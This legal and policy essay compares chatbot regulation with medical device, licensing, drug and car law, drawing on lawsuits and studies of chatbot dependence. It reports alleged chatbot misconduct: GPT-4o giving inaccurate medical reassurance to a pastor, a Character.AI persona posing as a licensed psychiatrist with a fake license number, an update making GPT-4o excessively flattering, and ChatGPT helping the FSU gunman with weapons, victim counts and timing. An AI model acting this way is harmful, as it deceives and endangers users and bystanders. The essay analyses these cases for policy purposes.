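If the chatbot is part of an app that its maker sells as a treatment for depression, it is a medical device. Before selling it, the maker should have identified bad advice about medication as a hazard and tested its safeguards. If the maker never got the authorization it needed, selling the app was illegal even before the woman used it. Once the maker learns that the app may have contributed to a serious injury, it has to report this to the FDA, normally within 30 days. The agency can order a recall in the worst cases. In the EU, the app would be in at least Class IIa, and probably a higher class because of the harm bad advice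 about medication can do.

If the same reply comes from a general-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer that it is not for medical use, the usual view is that none of this applies, so its maker doesn't have to test its advice about antidepressants or report the relapse to the FDA. If the chatbot gives a hundred other people the same advice, the agency may never notice a pattern. In either case, the woman could sue for negligence or a product defect, but not under federal device law, which doesn't give injured people a private right of action.

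Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI, alleges something close to the second scenario. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o at first advised him to consult a healthcare provider when he asked about numbness in his thigh, but it gave fewer disclaimers as the conversations got longer. Winters uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and the chatbot allegedly diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan.

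When Winters had dizzy spells, GPT-4o allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and not to consider his condition serious until he'd had another eight to ten episodes. When he asked about tenderness in his groin in July 2025, it told him this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had the pulmonary embolism, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

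According to *Reaching the last mile?*, a chatbot is more likely to be a medical device under European law if it interprets a user's symptoms, applies medical knowledge to that user's history and recommends what to do. Winters alleges that GPT-4o did all three, although European law does not cover his case. The study still places general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT outside the regulation in most cases, because their makers do not intend a medical use and warn users not to rely on them for health advice.

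The study leaves room for a different answer, though. Occasional replies that exceed a chatbot's stated role don't change its status, but repeated ones may lead a regulator to reconsider whether the company has described the chatbot correctly. Winters alleges that he received several hundred messages containing personalized and inaccurate medical advice. A regulator couldn't tell from one man's conversations how ChatGPT treats its users in general, but could find out by asking for OpenAI's records.

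### Whether health chatbots are already devices

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that uses people's medical records to answer their questions. The company says it does not intend the service for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, May 2026) that the service is a medical device anyway.

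Martin and Peile point out that the FDA does not have to accept a company's own description of its product's intended use. It can also consider the product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health. If ChatGPT Health has no effective limits on diagnosis, Martin and Peile argue, OpenAI has chosen to allow diagnosis, and the intended use includes it. One medical function can be enough to bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

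This argument works better for ChatGPT Health than for chatbots in general. If it were enough for a company to know that people look up their symptoms, a search engine would be a medical device too. But ChatGPT Health, unlike an ordinary search engine, reads a patient's blood tests and explains what they mean for that patient. The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a company intends a use because it hasn't limited it, since a company can fail to prevent a use without intending it. The FDA could make that inference, but a company would have good grounds to challenge it in court.

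Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, from December 2025, argues against treating wellness chatbots such as Ash and Wysa as medical devices, because they teach coping skills, offer mindfulness exercises and help users reconsider negative thoughts without claiming to diagnose or treat any disease. It also warns that the cost of regulation could raise the price of useful tools when millions of people have trouble finding a therapist. A device maker pays the FDA $11,423 a year just to register, and testing and reports cost more.

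Some of *Reason*'s evidence undermines its legal argument. It reports that Therabot, a generative chatbot from researchers at Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression by 51%. That is a good reason to let people use such chatbots, but it also suggests that they can treat an illness. The trial compared Therabot with people on a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations, so the result is little evidence of how safe an unmonitored wellness app is.

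The argument about cost is harder to answer. For someone who can't afford a therapist, an imperfect chatbot may be better than nothing, and Woebot's experience suggests that approval can be too expensive even for a company that wants it. This is a good argument for matching requirements to risk, but it doesn't justify exempting a chatbot that handles suicidal users just because its maker avoids the word "treatment".

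The two positions are compatible, because one essay is mainly about a service that interprets medical records and the other is about apps that teach coping skills. Neither fully deals with people who use an ordinary chatbot as a therapist. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that people use chatbots for mental health support, and come to depend on them, whatever developers call their products. A test based on the maker's intent is poorly suited to that kind of use.

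### Licensing the practitioner

Health law also regulates people. US states license doctors and therapists and forbid anyone else to practice. In August 2025 Illinois applied this approach to AI in the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for paperwork and, with a client's written consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They can't let it conduct therapy or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

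The Illinois act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health, so it can cover a wellness chatbot that the FDA would not regulate. Ash stopped accepting users in the state. According to the Associated Press, Slingshot, the company behind Ash, used the app to tell people in Illinois that the law had banned products like Ash while leaving its intended targets, unregulated chatbots, free to cause harm. Slingshot has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but it has a point. The act exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it never offered therapy.

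Pennsylvania is relying on a much older kind of law, the ban on practicing medicine without a license. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) describes how a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, a character with about 45,000 user interactions. When the investigator wrote that he felt sad and tired, Emilie replied that he might be depressed. The character also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and gave a fake license number. Pennsylvania sued the company on May 5, 2026, and asked for an order to stop the unlicensed practice.

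Character.AI says its characters are fictional and every chat includes a disclaimer. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer, told Payne that the case is novel because a user created the character, which raises the question of how closely the company must police its users. Still, the disclaimer may protect Character.AI less here than under device law. Pennsylvania's case concerns what Emilie claimed to be, so the state does not have to show that the company intended a medical use or that anyone was harmed.

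Injured users are borrowing the same idea. Winters and the family in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, a suit over a fatal overdose, both accuse ChatGPT of practicing medicine without authorization. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family is also using a California law that prohibits AI from implying that its medical advice comes from a licensed person. If courts accept the comparison with a doctor, it could also help plaintiffs because courts have far more experience deciding what a competent doctor would have done about a patient's dizzy spells than what a competent chatbot would have.

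The comparison to doctors is less useful for approving good chatbots. A doctor gets a license after years of training and can lose it, along with a livelihood, for serious mistakes. A state can't discipline software the same way, so a licensing law mostly sets out what a chatbot company must not do.

Utah has tried to create an exception with a pilot program, begun in January 2026, in which a chatbot made by Doctronic evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state's medical licensing board asked for the program to stop, arguing that each refill requires clinical judgment. Utah's AI office refused and said that doctors oversee renewals in the first phase. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Payne that the program probably doesn't comply with federal device law. Utah's AI director acknowledges that the state's temporary exemption doesn't affect that law.

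In principle, a chatbot can be subject to both systems. Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, argues that software can practice medicine and still be a device. The FDA's proposal to test software much as medical boards test doctors would bring the two systems closer. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over software that does a doctor's work.

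Licensing laws can stop a chatbot from posing as a psychiatrist, but a fine or an order to stop does not compensate anyone who has already followed its advice. These laws are also poorly suited to a companion chatbot that never mentions health and claims only to be a friend. Its user might talk to it for hours a day and gradually stop seeing other people without receiving anything a regulator would recognize as therapy.

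## The chatbot as a drug

Some critics of companion chatbots compare them to drugs instead of medical devices, but "drug" can mean either a medicine or a substance like alcohol or nicotine. If a chatbot is like a medicine, its maker should have to prove that it is safe and beneficial before selling it. If it is more like alcohol or nicotine, nobody expects it to be beneficial, and the law should limit who can use it and how much, and require warnings.

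### Medicine or addictive substance

In the Brookings Institution's *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), visiting scholar Gaia Bernstein points out that regulators require proof that drugs are safe before they are sold, but have long treated information technology differently. She also describes three layers of harm from companion chatbots: missing guardrails, addictive design, and damage to social skills, especially children's. Most legislative proposals, she writes, address only the missing guardrails.

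Public Citizen wants a drug-like standard for therapy chatbots, although the law treats them as devices. According to its publication Worst Pills, Best Pills, the group asked the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials before such a chatbot goes on sale. That is the number the agency has traditionally expected for a new drug.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, also compared AI models to drugs, but he was worried about models that find security flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, rather than about lonely users. On May 6, 2026, he said new models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

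The order President Trump signed on June 2 did much less. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, and quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media site NewsBusters, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks rejected the idea that the order could become an "FDA for AI". Hassett had borrowed drug law's approval process but not its concern for the user's health, and within a month the government had dropped the approval process too. Here the comparison to drugs suggested a procedure but did not decide which harm it should address.

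Others object to the comparison with an addictive substance. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that child suicides and violent shootings show a need for regulation. But it argues that lawmakers are copying an "online addiction" narrative from social media, which works very differently from chatbots, and that the resulting rules are too restrictive.

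In the United States, "drug" is currently only a metaphor for chatbots. Congress would have to pass a new law to put them under anything like drug rules.

### How disasters shaped drug law

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody tested the mixture for toxicity. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the remaining bottles only for mislabeling, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. In 1938 Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

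Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

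A disaster can make legislators willing to act without determining what they do. The new requirement did not address the harm thalidomide had caused, since the drug worked as a sedative and the 1938 rule had already kept it off the American market. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against expensive and useless drugs, and the scandal gave his bill the support it needed.

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes these trials as a way of producing information before sale. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to 3,000 patients.

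After approval, the company must report any serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning about it. Doctors and patients can also send in reports. The agency can then demand a stronger warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

Nutritional supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, have been subject to much lighter rules since 1994. Their makers must report serious side effects, but they don't need approval or proof of benefit unless they claim the product treats a disease. The FDA generally has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale.

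### Four comparisons from health policy

Cooper and colleagues used the difference between drugs and supplements to ask what responsible design means for chatbots that people use for mental well-being outside clinical care. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and medicine. The first 18 agreed on little, but they all found it useful to say that some chatbots resemble nutritional supplements and others resemble over-the-counter drugs. One health policy professor doubted that the public would ever see a chatbot's harms the way it sees a medication's harms.

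Cooper and colleagues then read more than 100 US policy documents and noticed that regulators also distinguish products from services, so they added two comparisons, one with a primary care provider and one with a yoga instructor. They tested the result in a final round of interviews, mostly with clinicians and medical researchers who had not taken part before.

| The chatbot is like | Type | What it guarantees | Example | Risks the experts ranked highest |
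|---|---|---|---|---|
| An over-the-counter drug | Product | Relief of a specific condition | A therapy chatbot that has passed clinical trials | Injury, ineffectiveness, unequal access |
| A primary care provider | Service | Relief, or referral to someone who can help | A therapy chatbot that refers users it cannot help | Injury, ineffectiveness, unequal access |
| A nutritional supplement | Product | Little or nothing | A chatbot that offers a proven therapy but does not guarantee to deliver it well | Replacing clinical care or self-care, giving a false picture of mental illness |
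| A yoga instructor | Service | Little or nothing | A journaling app that prompts reflection | Replacing clinical care or self-care, giving a false picture of mental illness |

The experts also wanted every chatbot to have an "active ingredient", a proven way to improve well-being, such as cognitive behavioral therapy. Ordinary ChatGPT has no stated active ingredient when someone uses it to unwind, and none of the experts cited a chatbot like that as an example of responsible design.

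Self-care includes seeing friends, so a user who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot and withdraws from other people suffers one of the harms that the experts in the table ranked highest for supplements and yoga instructors. Yet these comparisons also require a company to prove the least before it starts selling. Most of the experts added that adults are responsible for their own overuse once they have honest information. A lonely adult who became dependent on a chatbot treated like a supplement would therefore get little more than a warning.

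The experts disagreed about whether benefits for many users can justify severe harm to a few. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology thought they can. A psychiatric nurse cited lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Experts in ethics and human-centered design were much more reluctant to accept such harm. One asked, "is that the best we can do?" after imagining a regulator who dismissed the Character.AI death as a single case.

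The lamotrigine example is a good argument for tolerating some risk, but it depends on protections that chatbot users don't have. A patient takes lamotrigine for a serious illness, and the prescriber warns them of the risk and can stop the treatment at the first sign of a rash. A teenager using a companion app may have no illness to treat and nobody watching for side effects.

They also disagreed about whether a supplement-like chatbot is responsible. Some saw nothing wrong with an ineffective chatbot if it does no harm, while others thought limited usefulness was enough to disqualify it. A digital health professor considered tobacco-style warnings strong enough to put people off, but doubted they would work, since people eat potato chips with the nutrition label in front of them. Meanwhile, the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* reports that the share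 of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

Cooper and colleagues found many of their experts through their professional networks and chose not to interview users, so their four comparisons are better evidence of how experts reason than of which rules would work.

### Trials of dependence

Drug law has an advantage over product law here because it treats dependence as a harm in itself. The gamblers in *De Leon* lost because they had no physical injury, but US law ranks controlled substances partly by how readily people become dependent on them. To regulate chatbots similarly, officials would need evidence that chatbots cause dependence.

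The most cited trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

The random assignment supports conclusions about those differences. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who could choose their topics. These results still need some caution, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assigned version itself affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day,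 compared with 4.35 minutes for text.

The trial's best-known finding is that heavier daily use correlated with loneliness. Heavier users were also more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, so these correlations don't show that heavier use was the cause. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the research questions the team registered in advance, which were about voice and topic. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier.

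*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group had kept playing, while only 22% of the chatbot group had kept talking to Replika. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because the researchers chose the activity and paid for it.

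An experiment from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute comes closest to a drug trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to turn its friendliness up or down by a set amount. At the high end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while at the low end it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

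Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction people may want a thing more while liking it less. Participants at first rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. The researchers measured wanting by how sad participants felt when conversations ended, and this sadness was higher with the friendly versions and rose faster. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both growing wanting and shrinking liking. The friendly versions lifted people's mood briefly but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month.

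That pattern resembles dependence but isn't enough for a diagnosis. Feeling sadder when a conversation ends is very different from losing a job or a marriage because of chatbot use. The comparison was also between two kinds of chatbot, so it shows the effect of friendly design, not of chatbots in general.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group ended up about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company, and some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. If that explains the result, rules that cover only companion chatbots would miss part of the problem. The effect was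 small, though, and participants knew which group they were in. People who felt unable to go two weeks without AI probably didn't sign up.

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots have reached different conclusions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, found that companionship use predicted lower well-being about a year later, through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for the follow-up, and their use was not randomly assigned. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024), a survey of 404 regular users, found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a benefit, but one of its experiments measured loneliness just before and after a 15-minute conversation.

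On this evidence, a companion chatbot might fail as a medicine, since nobody has shown a lasting benefit. But the trials do not show that it is addictive in the way nicotine is. The evidence best supports the more modest claim that some designs create attachment without improving anyone's health. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a report for the US Congress, suggests that lawmakers consider funding long-term studies.

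### The arithmetic of rare harms

Even a perfect trial would probably miss the harms behind the lawsuits. If each user has a probability *p* of suffering some serious harm, the chance that a trial with *n* people contains no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a trial with no cases, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

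A trial of 3,000 people that finds no cases of a harm can't rule out a rate of up to about one in 1,000. If 50,000 people take the drug, it could harm up to about 50 of them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 900 million a week.

| People in a trial with no cases | Highest rate it leaves open | Possible victims among 900 million users |
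|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that trial participants resemble the people who will use the chatbot, but researchers often exclude anyone who is suicidal.

Suicide is even harder to study because it also happens without chatbots. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so researchers would expect 0.03 deaths among 3,000 people in four weeks. If a chatbot doubled the risk, the expected number would rise to 0.06, a difference no trial of that size could detect.

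Drug regulators deal with this problem by collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Chatbots had no comparable system when Morrin and colleagues, mostly psychiatrists and researchers at King's College London, analyzed 185 accounts that a support group had gathered through its website. Clinicians who read them found signs of delusions in 102 and social isolation in more than half. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

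The accounts can't establish how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them, because nobody verified them and they came from people who had visited the site to report harm. They can still give an early warning. Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI extended its chatbot's memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Morrin and colleagues note that the cluster may simply reflect growing use. A reporting system could help distinguish between these explanations if it recorded the model version and the number of users, but the support group's form for relatives recorded only which chatbot the person had used.

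### Where the comparison fails

A drug is a fixed compound, and a company that changes the formula generally needs the FDA's permission. A chatbot company may change its model every month. If every update needed a new trial, the results would often apply to a model that people no longer used. But if updates were exempt from trials, the GPT-4o update would not have needed approval.

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that the FDA should put less emphasis on approval and more on continuous monitoring when medical AI changes with use. Until such a system exists, she would rely on product liability suits to uncover information about risks, as she thinks they can for new technologies such as fracking. Her approach suits chatbots better than one-time approval does, but a settlement like Garcia's can end a case before much information comes out.

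Dose is also hard to define. Fang and colleagues measured it in minutes a day, and heavier users did worse. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but minutes a day made no difference. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's friendliness and found that people became most attached to a moderately friendly version, because the friendliest one put them off. None of these experiments supports a particular legal limit, such as two hours a day, though one would be easy to write.

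Approval before release would also raise a constitutional problem if courts treat chatbot output as speech, a question Judge Conway left undecided. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, which may wait years for a decision.

Age limits could also be struck down. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. A state that defended a chatbot law with the daily-use finding from Fang and colleagues would invite the same objection. The experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues would be stronger evidence, although neither was about children. Rules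 that apply regardless of what the chatbot writes, such as the break reminders in some state laws, should be easier to defend.

### People who never took the drug

Researchers in a drug trial look for side effects in the people who take the drug, so they would not count the injury to a man whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, or to someone whom a user attacks with the chatbot's help. Five of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied described harm to others, but the form for relatives had no box for it. Nearly all of the 13 specific harms the form listed, including divorce and loss of a home, happen to the user.

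Drug law gives some protection to people other than the user. Thalidomide's worst victims were babies whose mothers had taken it, and regulators now look for such effects. Many states also let the victim of a drunk driver sue the bar that kept serving the driver. A chatbot company would be in a similar position to the bar if it kept a conversation going after a user had described a plan to hurt someone. However, the company may have nobody watching the conversation, whereas a bartender can see that a customer is drunk.

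## The chatbot as a vehicle

Drug trials count harm to the people who take the drug, but car regulation also has to consider pedestrians. Car law is therefore a natural model for cases in which a chatbot helps its user injure someone else. It also divides responsibility among more parties than the law on products, publishing, devices or drugs does.

### How car law divides responsibility

American states license drivers and can take a license away for drunk or reckless driving. They also register each car to an owner, whom the police can trace through the license plate. An owner who lends a car to someone obviously unfit to drive may be liable for negligent entrustment. Florida is stricter. Since *Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson* (1920), its courts have treated a car as a "dangerous instrumentality", so the owner is generally liable for harm caused by the careless driving of anyone they let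 use it.

The manufacturer has to meet federal safety standards, including those for brakes and seat belts, but it certifies its own cars and doesn't need a regulator's permission to sell them. (In the European Union, an authority approves each type of car first.) If the company later discovers a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It then has to notify owners and normally repair the cars for free. Police reports of fatal crashes are used to compile national statistics. Nearly every state requires liability insurance so that an injured pedestrian can collect money even if the driver can't afford to pay. Massachusetts was the first to require it, in 1927.

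One crash can involve most of these rules. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a cyclist, the driver's insurer may pay the cyclist and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Reports of similar crashes may lead NHTSA to press for a recall.

### From careless drivers to unsafe cars

For decades, American officials and carmakers blamed crashes on drivers, or "the nut behind the wheel". This was reasonable, since most crashes do involve a driver's mistake, but it didn't explain why some people survived crashes that killed others. In 1942 the engineer Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls from great heights, and concluded that survival depended heavily on what they had landed on. In a car crash, the equivalent surfaces were the dashboard and the steering column.

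Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, used a different metaphor in his 1959 article "Epidemic on the Highways". He compared crashes to a disease, which implied that the car should be redesigned, just as health officials would clean up a water supply instead of blaming people for drinking from it.

The courts were slower to change. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a man had died when another car hit the side of his Chevrolet station wagon, and his widow argued that the frame should have had side rails. A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for General Motors, accepting that the company could foresee collisions but holding that they were not part of a car's intended purpose. The FDA uses a similar idea of intended use to decide whether software is a medical device.

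Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, had published *Unsafe at Any Speed* a few months earlier. The book argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly and chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The scandal helped pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards and oversee recalls.

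In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the head of its driver, Erling Larsen. Larsen did not claim that the car had caused the collision. The appeals court in St. Louis held that General Motors still had to take reasonable care to protect him in a collision, and could be liable for any injury the design had added. Other courts followed, and in 1977 the Chicago court abandoned *Evans*.

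| Year | US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9.4 | |
| 1956 | 6.1 | −35% |
| 1966 | 5.5 | −10% |
| 1976 | 3.3 | −40% |
| 1986 | 2.5 | −24% |

The death rate fell much faster in the decade after the 1966 act than in the decade before it, but that doesn't prove the act was responsible. The rate had fallen almost as fast between 1946 and 1956, without any federal standards. It had also risen in the early 1960s, so some improvement was likely anyway. Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, and roads and emergency care were improving. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the benefit of safer cars was canceled out because people drove them more recklessly and killed more pedestrians.

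Comparisons between cars with and without a safety feature are better evidence. A 2015 NHTSA study by Charles Kahane used such comparisons to estimate that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Yet in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore a belt. Use rose after New York became the first state to require it, in 1984, so the benefit of belts depended on requiring drivers to wear them as well as requiring manufacturers to install them.

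*Larsen* suggests a way to think about suicide cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI*. The suicidal thoughts that OpenAI says Adam Raine already had would correspond to the car collision, and the company wouldn't be liable for them. But a company that knows many of its users will go through such a crisis would have to design its chatbot not to make one worse.

### Licenses, recalls and insurance for AI

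Megan Garcia's remark to senators about seat belts is one of several borrowings from car law. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that an agency license companies to develop the most powerful models. The same month, Microsoft called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, citing school buses and trains among its examples. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for compulsory liability insurance.

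These proposals apply mostly to developers. Altman's license would have tested the developer, whereas a driving license tests the driver. Hardly anyone suggests an exam for chatbot users, and the closest equivalent is an age check. Insurance would also be hard to price at first, because AI insurers have very few past claims to learn from, while car insurers have a century of them.

Incident reporting has advanced furthest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But much of the definition of such an incident depends on a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a shooter killed two people with a chatbot's help, the attack would fall well below that threshold. For makers of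 the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, and a single death can count.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). For a vehicle, this would be close to a stop-sale order. A recall deals with cars already on the road, but Uthmeier's request is more like closing the design office and wouldn't in itself change the chatbot that people already use.

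### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, is suing OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner. She alleges in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, some of them about his loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings.

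ChatGPT allegedly identified Ikner's stepmother's handgun and shotgun from photographs, explained how to use them, and told him how many victims it usually takes for a shooting to become national news. He asked when the student union was busiest, and it answered weekday lunchtimes, from 11:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. The attack began at 11:57 a.m. on a Thursday. Joshi says that Ikner had also asked that day how the country would react to a shooting at the university and what would happen to the shooter, and that ChatGPT answered without referring the conversation to a person.

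State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about times, places and weapons, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Two wounded bystanders sued in July (*Elizabeth Mall complaint*, 2026; *Madison Askins complaint*, 2026). Reese Gourley, another survivor, sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

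Some of the alleged help probably made little difference. Joshi herself says the shotgun failed to fire, so the instructions for it led to no deaths, and any student could have guessed that the union is crowded at lunch. Her better argument is that anyone who had read the whole series of chats would have realized that Ikner was planning an attack, and that OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to notice this and alert a person.

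Besides denying that it could have known of the plan, OpenAI told the court it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360. In a later motion against three of the suits, it said it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A company spokesperson also said that the information was widely available online and that ChatGPT had not encouraged any harm, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*.

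American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime, but the maker of a dangerous machine can owe a duty to people who never bought or used it. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders after a road grader reversed into a woman. Joshi calls her husband a foreseeable bystander and argues that he had no chance to inspect ChatGPT for dangers. Courts have used similar reasoning in machinery cases.

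That reply works best if ChatGPT is a product, so OpenAI has good reason to deny that it is one. Joshi points out that OpenAI's website calls ChatGPT a product, but this is weak evidence, since banks call their mortgages products too. Her stronger point is that OpenAI, like a carmaker, distributes the same thing to millions of people.

If a driver deliberately runs people over in a car that works properly, the victims' families can rarely recover anything from the manufacturer. OpenAI similarly argues that ChatGPT gave accurate factual information and a criminal misused it. Joshi can reply that a car has no record of what its driver is planning, whereas Ikner had described his state of mind to ChatGPT for months. She must also answer the company's First Amendment defense.

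Joshi borrows from car law in her claim for negligent entrustment. She says OpenAI was like an owner who keeps lending a car to a dangerous driver, because it could have suspended Ikner's account at any time. Such an owner is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the danger. Joshi doesn't identify any employee who read the chats and relies instead on what Ikner typed. The hardest question for the court may be whether a company knows something merely because its computers have processed it.

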